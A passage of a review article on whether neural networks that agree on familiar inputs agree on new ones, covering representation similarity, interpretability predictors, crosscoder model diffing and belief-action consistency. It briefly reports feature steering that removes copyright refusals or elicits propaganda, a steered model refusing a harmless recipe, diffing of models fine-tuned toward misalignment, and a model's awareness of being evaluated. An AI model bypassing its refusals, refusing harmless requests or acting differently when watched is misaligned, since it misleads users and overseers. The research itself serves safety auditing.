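
For these networks, matching similarity matrices on familiar inputs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement on new ones. Agreement depends on how each network responds to changes along input directions that never varied in training.

Networks that give the same answers have less freedom to differ inside if they must keep working when someone adds random noise to their weights. Such networks have to use representations that reflect the task. Requiring robustness to input noise or low error on unseen data does not have this effect. Braun and colleagues found the same principles in simulations of nonlinear networks.

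Their equations describe which solutions exist, whatever method finds them. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) study which solutions stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches. For a related type of linear network, they prove that two networks of different widths and depths, trained on different data, end up with the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. Most perfect solutions do not have this property, so the training method must favour the ones that do. Networks can therefore converge even though good performance does not require it. Ziyin and Chuang say their proof suggests at least six ways convergence can break down, and real language models are not linear.

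### Sharing information without using the same cues

Almudévar and Ortega describe the relation between the two kinds of similarity in terms of information. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two models' representations of an input X, and let Y be the answer to a task. The representations are functionally similar for Y if, once one of them is known, the other adds nothing about Y:

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

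I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The representations are representationally similar if the same condition holds with the whole input X in place of Y. If a task has a definite answer, that answer depends only on X, so representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for all such tasks.

Two systems can give the same answers but work differently inside, because a task may need only part of the input. Two models that identify birds perfectly both keep the information about whether a picture shows a bird, but one may discard the colour of the sky and the other the shape of the leaves. Similarity on a detailed task carries over to a coarser one. If two representations contain the same information about an animal's species, they also contain the same information about whether it is a bird. But a new task may depend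 on a detail that only one model kept.

"Similar" here means that an ideal reader could extract exactly equivalent information from the representations. Two models with equivalent representations can still give different answers if their last layers use that information differently.

Stitching can hide such differences. Smith and colleagues, cited by Athanasiadis and colleagues, trained image classifiers to use different visual cues for the same task and found that they could still be stitched together. For example, with Teney and colleagues' photographs of birds in nature and cars in cities, one classifier might use shape and another background. The map between them can learn to turn "bird shape" into "natural background". The stitched model then does well on photographs like these, although the two original classifiers would label a bird in a street differently.

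Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test. Starting from random noise, they generate images that one model's early layers represent almost exactly as they represent an ordinary photograph, however different the images look. They train the stitching map on these images and test it on ordinary photographs. If the other model responds differently to the generated images, the map learns the wrong correspondence and the score drops. The test revealed differences that ordinary stitching had missed, including between ordinarily trained classifiers and those trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images.

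### One task, several methods

Two systems can give the same answers by different methods. On a clock face, for example, 9 + 10 is 7. One way to do this addition is to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Another is to mark both numbers on the dial and find the midpoint between the marks. The pairs 3 and 4, 1 and 6, and 9 and 10 all add up to 7. From the centre, the first two midpoints lie in the direction of 3.5 on the dial, and the third lies in the opposite direction. All three midpoints are therefore on one line through the centre, and that line identifies the sum.

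In 2023 Zhong and colleagues found versions of both methods in small neural networks trained on this kind of arithmetic, known as modular addition. They called adding angles the "clock" and using the midpoint the "pizza". The midpoint method is fragile when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and a small disturbance can change its direction. Adding angles doesn't have this weakness, so two networks could get every sum right and still react differently to noise.

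In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks that do the same task by different methods. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to n exactly once, and converted each program into a network. Four of the programs sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, n. The other two look for duplicates, since a list of n numbers between 1 and n must contain them all if none repeats. Sun and Toneva then generated 100 variants of each network that kept its method, and all 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

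The methods agree only as long as the list contains no number above n. With n = 3, a program that sorts would reject the list 1, 2, 5, but a program that only looks for duplicates would accept it. Testing the programs on familiar inputs would not reveal the difference.

Sun and Toneva test for shared methods, without needing to know what the methods are, by checking whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to another model's. Their score is near 1 when the representations are about equally close to both. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting programs and programs that look for duplicates.

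Sun and Toneva also compared language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had traced the circuits, or parts of the models, that produce "Mary". Two sizes of GPT-2 shared one circuit, and Pythia models of various sizes shared a different one. The similarity scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain. They tested only sentences of this type, so the results do not show on which other sentences the two circuits would give different answers.

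### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell ask when agreement in predictions guarantees a shared concept. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to a pair of observations X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, something the agent does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. The latent must account for the whole connection between the observations, a condition called mediation:

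P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that it can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

Temperature is an example. A measurement in any one region of a gas at equilibrium reveals it, and once it is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about a distant one. Since both regions contain information about the temperature, any latent that accounts for all of the correlation between them must also contain that information. So if Bob predicts the two regions exactly as Alice does, she can in principle calculate the temperature from his latent, even if he has no word for it.

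Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also use X₂ as his latent, so X₂ must determine Alice's latent too.

The theorem still works when mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The same side will usually come up more often in both batches. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. Their theorem then implies that an agent who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side, compared with 1 bit if both sides were equally likely.

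Approximate agreement in predictions is a harder problem. In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader asked whether the theorem would still apply if one agent predicted slightly better than the other. Someone, evidently Wentworth or Lorell, replied that the theorems are not always robust in that case, although a version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction is. This is a serious limitation for learned systems, because their output probabilities almost never match exactly.

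It is also unclear how many useful concepts are natural latents. Temperature might determine whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goosebumps, but neither observation reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a looser, "stochastic" natural latent like this exists, so does one that each observation nearly determines. In the mirror example, that second latent might be whether the air is above or below the fogging point. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an online post, presented a proof in 2025, but one step was invalid. A follow-up post offered a new proof in August 2026.

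Unlike the other results, the theorem gives a guarantee about new inputs. If Alice and Bob agree in advance about the probabilities of future observations, the relation between their latents continues to hold as those observations come in. But the theorem doesn't cover observations on which their predictions differ. Bob's latent may also contain much more than Alice's, and the theorem doesn't restrict how he uses the extra content.

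## Can a system's internals show how it will treat new inputs?

Models with similar representations can answer new inputs differently, but how a model processes familiar inputs may show which rule it will follow on new ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

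### Predicting which rule a model has learned

The models labelled strings of brackets "true" or "false". In training, the "true" strings, such as "(())", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, with each closing bracket after the opening bracket it matched. The "false" strings, such as "((()", had unequal numbers. A model could label every training string correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Strings such as "))((", which never appeared in training, are "true" under the counting rule but "false" under the nesting rule.

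Li and colleagues varied the number of layers from one to three, the number of attention heads, the random seeds and the strength of weight decay, a training setting that pushes parameters towards zero. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kind. On 1,000 new strings like "))((", a model that checks nesting perfectly would answer "false" every time, while one that only counts brackets never would. Sixty-six models never answered "false", and 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time. For some settings, changing only a random seed changed the share of "false" answers by more than 90 percentage points.

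Eighteen one-layer models followed a third, unplanned rule and answered "true" whenever a new string began with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, where it is right only about 75% of the time. Many other one-layer models seemed to use the rule on new strings for a time before they settled on counting. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the 18 models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

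Li and colleagues examined a model's attention heads to predict its rule without showing it any new strings. An attention head gives each token a weight that determines how much information the model takes from it. The researchers looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model produces its label.

A string breaks the nesting rule wherever the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In "))((", this is true at the first three brackets and false at the fourth. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j, and a(j) the weight on that position. A head tracks the nesting of a string if there is a threshold t such that

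a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j), or a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j)

Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its weights alone separated rule-breaking positions from the rest in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head answered "false" to most of the new strings. But 32% of the models that answered this way had no hierarchical head, so checking for one would miss them.

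Depth and weight decay also affected which rule a model learned, so the heads might not improve on predictions made from the training settings alone. Li and colleagues tested this on models they had not used to fit their predictors. The table gives the probability that each predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another sort, where 0.5 is guessing. The attention statistics are 15 numbers, such as the largest weight in a head, that are defined without reference to nesting.

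| Information used | Training settings seen before | Training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics on familiar strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a developer knows how similar models turned out, the training settings are the best predictor of a model's behavior on new inputs. For a combination of settings that nobody has tried, they are almost useless, but the attention patterns still help.

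### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Hierarchical heads presumably predict the nesting rule because they carry it out. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head in a model weight all tokens equally, which erases any pattern, and retested the model on the new strings.

The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to positions where the closing brackets are ahead. Sign-matching heads do this only if the closing brackets are still ahead at the end of the string, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. The new strings all end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so on them sign-matching heads give more weight to positions that do not break the rule. After the change, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often and models with sign-matching heads followed it more often,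 although the two types of head were equally good signs that a model had learned the rule. Changing one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule, even though the heads interfere with it. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on new strings.

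This finding applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured the rule-breaking positions on new ones. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, erasing the patterns of either type tended to reduce nesting. So someone who saw only familiar strings could predict a model's rule from its heads, but could not tell whether a particular head would help or hinder that rule.

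Experiments on familiar strings would not have revealed the heads' roles either. Erasing the patterns lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues think models may contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but are unreliable on new ones. If so, a part that seems dispensable in ordinary tests could still matter on new inputs.

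### A second test on English questions

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. A typical training example changes "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

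All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences. In 59 of them, a head in the first three layers put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began, in at least 80% of familiar examples. The reported figures imply that about 45 of these 59 models (76%) favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with 8 of the other 20 (40%). Having such a head is a weaker sign of how a model will treat new sentences than the sign in the bracket task, because about two thirds of all the models favoured the main-clause rule.

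Erasing the patterns of these heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads were correlated with the rule but did not measurably help or hinder it. This does not prove that the heads play no part, because a backup mechanism could also explain the lack of an effect.

### Causal features and errors on new inputs

Another experiment seems to support the opposite view, that researchers should look for the features that produce a model's answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which questions Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, would get wrong. In one of their five tasks, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Earlier researchers had found that models do this by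 comparing the price with each limit. To locate these comparisons in the model, Huang and colleagues copied part of its internal activity from one question into another and looked for the part that changed the answer as expected if it held the results of the comparisons.

Huang and colleagues then used these representations to judge the model's answers to new questions. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question in an unfamiliar format. They copy its representation of the comparisons into several questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model now answers "yes" to those too, it has probably used its usual method on the new question, so they predict that its answer was right. They call this counterfactual simulation. For comparison, they trained a probe to predict errors from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, without checking whether that activity affected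 the answer.

On familiar price questions, the probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95.5% of the time, and counterfactual simulation did so 90.7% of the time. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, such as by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, the probe's rate fell to 62.7%, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 85.6%. Across ten such changes to the five tasks, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight.

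Counterfactual simulation works only if researchers already know something about how the model solves the task. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers subjects from international law to abstract algebra, and researchers know of no single method the model uses to answer all its questions. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation was slightly worse at predicting whether the model's answers were correct than the model's own confidence was.

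Huang and colleagues' findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' because the two concern different predictions. Huang and colleagues use counterfactual simulation, which needs the new question, to check whether one model is still using a known method. Li and colleagues compared many models and used only familiar inputs to predict which rule each would apply. Across models, a feature can be a good sign of which rule a model will apply without carrying out that rule. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers can link red hair with tolerance of painkillers by observation alone.

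The two studies disagree about a broader claim. Huang and colleagues write that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. The heads in the question task are a possible counterexample, though their signal was modest. Sign-matching heads are not a clear counterexample, because erasing them changed the answers, which shows that they have a causal role. Huang and colleagues also found representations that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. A feature may therefore not be useful for prediction even if intervening on it changes the answer.

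Li and colleagues tested only small models. Their bracket models had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and their question models had about 19 million. They also knew in advance which rules the models might learn, and could train hundreds of models to see which signs went with which rule. They expect individual heads to be less informative in larger models, where researchers also rarely know the possible rules. Huang and colleagues studied a far larger model, but they predicted only whether its answers would be correct.

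When a model's size makes it hard to study, researchers could instead study a small model that uses the same method. Sun and Toneva propose this for Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which use the same circuit to complete sentences about John and Mary. The small model would be a reliable stand-in only on inputs where both models still use that circuit.

### Searching for unknown differences

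Researchers who don't know which rules two models might have learned can search the models' internals for differences of any kind. This is called model diffing, after the software that shows programmers what changed between two versions of a file. Many methods use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, or dictionary. Researchers can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to percent signs and another to requests for harmful instructions.

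A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. If h_A(x) and h_B(x) are the models' representations of input x, then

h_A(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^A + b_A

h_B(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^B + b_B

Here f_j(x) is the activity of feature j, which is the same for both models. The vectors d_j^A and d_j^B are the directions that represent the feature in models A and B, and b_A and b_B are constants. If d_j^B is close to zero and d_j^A is not, the feature seems to exist only in model A.

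Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these apparent differences are false. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty during training:

penalty = Σ_j f_j(x) (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

Suppose a concept is strong in model A and weak in model B. Keeping a direction for it in B may increase the penalty more than it improves accuracy, so training shrinks that direction to zero and the concept appears to be missing from B.

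A crosscoder can also split a concept that is equally strong in both models into two features, one for each model. If the directions have length 1 and the activity is 1, the penalty for a shared feature is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The penalty for two separate features is also 2, since 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 2, Google's open 2-billion-parameter model, from before and after its training as a chatbot. The original type of crosscoder listed 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most of them also helped to describe the earlier version's activity. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising the lengths of their directions, so two separate features take up more of the limit than one shared feature. By the same check, most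 of the features that this crosscoder listed as unique to the chat version were unique to it. Some responded to false statements by the user, and others to particular reasons for refusing a request.

Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference the features explained by adding the chat version's features to the earlier version's activity and running the result through the chat version's remaining layers. This removed 78% of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the chat version's outputs over nine tokens near the start of each response, and 59% over whole responses. But over whole responses, the part of the chat version's activity that the dictionary missed was slightly more informative than the part it captured. A list of features from a crosscoder can therefore leave out much of what makes two models behave differently.

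### Comparing models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models of different designs. They reserved part of the dictionary for features found in only one model, because ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. They tested these features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activity or subtracting it. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the Communist Party feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Steering Llama with the same feature had almost no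 effect.

Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but they also found a difference they had not expected. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and a DeepSeek model had no matching feature. When they weakened the feature, GPT-OSS-20B stopped refusing, but it mostly invented text instead of reciting the original. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

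Most features that the method listed as unique to one model did not match a meaningful difference in behaviour. In a test on artificial data, where 102 concepts belonged to only one of two simulated models, reserving features recovered more of these concepts but usually also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety checks because they think missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false one. They recommend using the method for screening, followed by other tests. They also note that a feature unique to Qwen shows only that Llama has no matching direction, not that it lacks the concept.

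Steering shows that a feature can change a model's answers, but not how often the feature will make the unaltered models disagree on new questions. To predict how often, researchers would also need to know which questions activate the feature and how strongly.

Crosscoders are less reliable at finding the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed a version that prioritises directions that change between the original and fine-tuned models. They tested it on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each trained to show a specific behaviour, such as believing false facts or emergent misalignment. It isolated features that caused these behaviours and did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, but it only matched methods that use no dictionary of features.

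Developers have also used model diffing on larger systems. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it to trace how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became aware during training that it was being evaluated.

### Feature dictionaries that change with the seed

A feature that appears in only one model's dictionary may come from how the dictionary was trained rather than from a difference between the models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, and 42% for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000.

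Researchers who trained a separate dictionary on each of two identical copies of Llama would find that most features in one had no match in the other. The unmatched features were often easy to interpret. One in Pythia responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

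A crosscoder trains only one dictionary, so there is no need to match two, but its results also depend on the seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders on Llama and Qwen that differed in seed or the share of reserved features. All five contained the general feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and four contained the one for American exceptionalism. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three. A single crosscoder may therefore miss a real difference between the models.

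The features that vary may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because smaller models and dictionaries tend to share more features, as Paulo and Belrose found.

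Gerasimov and colleagues then removed either stable or unstable features and measured how well the rest reproduced GPT-2's activity and its predictions. Removing unstable features did much less damage, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Many unstable features responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or groups of related meanings.

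The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered nearly the same region of the model's activity in each dictionary. As with rotated representations, two dictionaries can contain different features and still describe the same structure. Comparing whole regions might therefore produce fewer false differences than comparing features one by one.

Researchers are also trying to make the dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and started a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it described GPT-2's activity almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) traces part of the instability to sparse autoencoders using separate parameters to detect a feature and to write it back. It reports that a new training method makes dictionaries from different seeds more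 alike. Both methods make a list of features easier to reproduce, but a reproducible list can still leave out differences that matter on new inputs.

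## Does a language model act on what it believes?

Knowing that two models share beliefs helps predict their behavior only if each model acts on its beliefs. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance, then turns down a bet on it at two to one, which is worth taking at any probability above one third. The model may have refused because its belief differs from the number it stated, because it avoids risk, or because its belief had no effect on its choice. A single answer cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers compare many answers about the same case.

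### Predicting decisions from a single number

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict how a model answers many questions about that case. They used three topics: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result. Each topic had 500 cases, and nine models each received 16 separate prompts per case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely", and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

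Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In the first wording, the model was told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In the second, a missed case was four times as bad as a needless test. The third was a bet that won four points or lost one. Anyone who maximises expected value would make the same choice under all three wordings.

If z is the model's credence in a case, Smolin and Wilder assume that it says "yes" to decision j with a probability given by

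logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The constants α_j and β_j belong to the decision and stay the same for every case, while z belongs to the case and stays the same for every decision. Because β_j is positive, a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, which is its effective threshold. If α_j and β_j are both 2, the threshold is about 27%. The model then says "yes" 2% of the time at a credence of 5%, and 94% of the time at a credence of 60%. Smolin and Wilder also assume that, given z, the 16 answers are independent, so z has to account for everything that links them.

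They estimated the constants on some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Using two numbers per case instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

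Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict kinds of decision that they had left out when estimating the constants. They replaced the separate constants with a single pair and compared the credence with the threshold τ that the prompt implies:

logit P(yes) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They estimated α and β from two of the three wordings and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with the three subjects, and then left out a wording and a subject together. Predictions for the strongest models put almost all pairs of cases in the right order and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much worse than before. So an observer who had seen a strong model's decisions only about werewolves and experiments could predict whether it would screen a patient, given its answers to a few other questions about that patient.

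A model can be predictable in this sense and still not follow its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. A model that turns down a bet at 60% credence may still be guided by its belief, but use a threshold of 70% when the odds call for 33%. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, and their stated probabilities alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers together.

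A model's beliefs can vary between runs because it reasons in writing before it answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject and state a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different ones. Two runs can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient and act differently.

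These results concern single decisions with two possible states of the world. Smolin and Wilder also kept only cases in which all 16 answers were in a readable format, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

### The belief-action gap

An agent that takes many steps can go wrong because it misjudges its situation, because it wants the wrong outcome, or because it fails to act on what it believes and wants. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B moved through a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze but no record of its earlier moves, reasoned in writing, and chose left, right, up or down. The 200 runs contained 3,194 decisions.

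The researchers used probes to read the model's position, and whether it had the key and had opened the door, from its internal activity. Together the probes gave a probability q(s) for each possible state s. The researchers then estimated how much the model valued each state from its own choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If s_a is the state that action a leads to from s, and g is the value of a state, the method assumes that the model chooses a with probability

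P(a | s) = exp(g(s_a)) / Σ_a′ exp(g(s_a′))

and looks for the values that best fit the observed moves.

The regret of an action is the value it loses compared with the best action in the same state. Since the agent may be unsure of its state, Okcu and colleagues average the regret over q:

Δ = E_q[max_a′ g(s_a′)] − E_q[g(s_a)]

Adding and subtracting max_a′ E_q[g(s_a′)], the expected value of the best single action under that belief, splits Δ into two parts:

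R = max_a′ E_q[g(s_a′)] − E_q[g(s_a)]

I = E_q[max_a′ g(s_a′)] − max_a′ E_q[g(s_a′)]

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the action that is best given its belief. I is the value of perfect information, the value the agent would gain by learning its state before choosing.

Suppose that an agent gives a 70% chance to being in cell A and a 30% chance to being in cell B, and can choose among three actions:

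| Action | Value in cell A | Value in cell B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Right | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Up | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

An agent that knew which cell it was in could always get 10 points. This agent doesn't know, so its expected reward is 8 if it goes up and 7 if it goes left. If it goes left, its expected regret is 10 − 7 = 3. One point of that is the belief-action gap, because going up was worth one point more, and the other two are the value of knowing the cell. If it goes up, the gap is zero, but its expected regret is still 2 because it doesn't know where it is.

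Okcu and colleagues also made the model choose without writing anything first, to see what reasoning contributes. The table gives averages over all 3,194 decisions.

| Quantity | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty (entropy) of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

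Reasoning narrowed the gap between the model's actions and those implied by its decoded belief, although that belief became less sharp. On states absent from their training data, the probes identified the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The gap also narrowed, from 0.514 to 0.288, on decisions where the probes read every part of the state correctly both before and after reasoning, so probe errors do not explain the change. The decoded belief may be less sharp after reasoning because the end of the text holds less information about location. The model has usually chosen its move by then, since its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

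The estimated values are the weak point. On held-out states, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the values do not describe the model's preferences, a large gap may show only that the estimate is poor. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, so the gaps of 0.467 and 0.268 may not be in the same units. The gap fell at every setting of the method that they tried, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

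A control experiment in a separate four-room maze shows that the fit was poor because of the model's choices. Its internal activity contained enough information to identify the best move, even where the model made a different one. The same method predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves, but 96.0% of the best moves when the researchers trained it to predict those instead.

Other evidence does not depend on the estimated values. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues picked these cases from failures, so the cases show that this can happen but not how often. As the model reasoned, the researchers also tracked its preferred move and asked it six questions about its current state. In 682 changes of preferred move, the correctness of any of the six answers changed only 14 times, so the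 model seldom changed its move because it had corrected a mistake about the maze.

The written reasoning, by contrast, had a strong effect. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, without giving any new information about the maze. If the move the model would otherwise have made had a probability below 70% at that point, it switched to its second choice every time. If the probability was 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

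### Stated beliefs and role-play

Social scientists sometimes use language models to play people in simulated experiments, and want to predict how the simulated people will behave. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether asking the model is enough to find out. They used the trust game, in which a player gets $10 and decides how much to send to a stranger, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it.

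The researchers first asked Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 how traits such as age, education and openness affect how much people send. Each model then role-played 50 invented people with various traits. The median rank correlation between the predicted and simulated orders ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. All three models predicted the order for openness exactly. For education, the predicted order was partly reversed in every test.

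Explaining the game before asking for predictions did not help. The median correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.40 for Gemma and the smaller Llama, and barely changed for the larger Llama. Putting a model's own predictions into the role-play prompt raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to about 0 for Gemma. In a six-round version of the game, the models' forecasts of their own transfers were mostly less accurate for rounds further ahead.

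These results look much worse than Smolin and Wilder's, but the two studies test different things. Smolin and Wilder asked for a probability and a decision about the same patient. Mannekote and colleagues asked for a belief about people in general, then checked it against a pattern across 50 separate role-plays, each run without the others in view. To act on a belief that older people send more, a model playing a 70-year-old would need the amount it sends when playing a 30-year-old. The correlations are also coarse, because a trait with two values, such as being a US citizen or not, can only be ordered correctly or in reverse.

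The choice of models may also have contributed to the inconsistency. The larger Llama is one of the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length might be more consistent. They did not test any, so their experiment cannot show how much of the inconsistency would disappear in a more capable model.

### Implanting a belief and watching the behaviour

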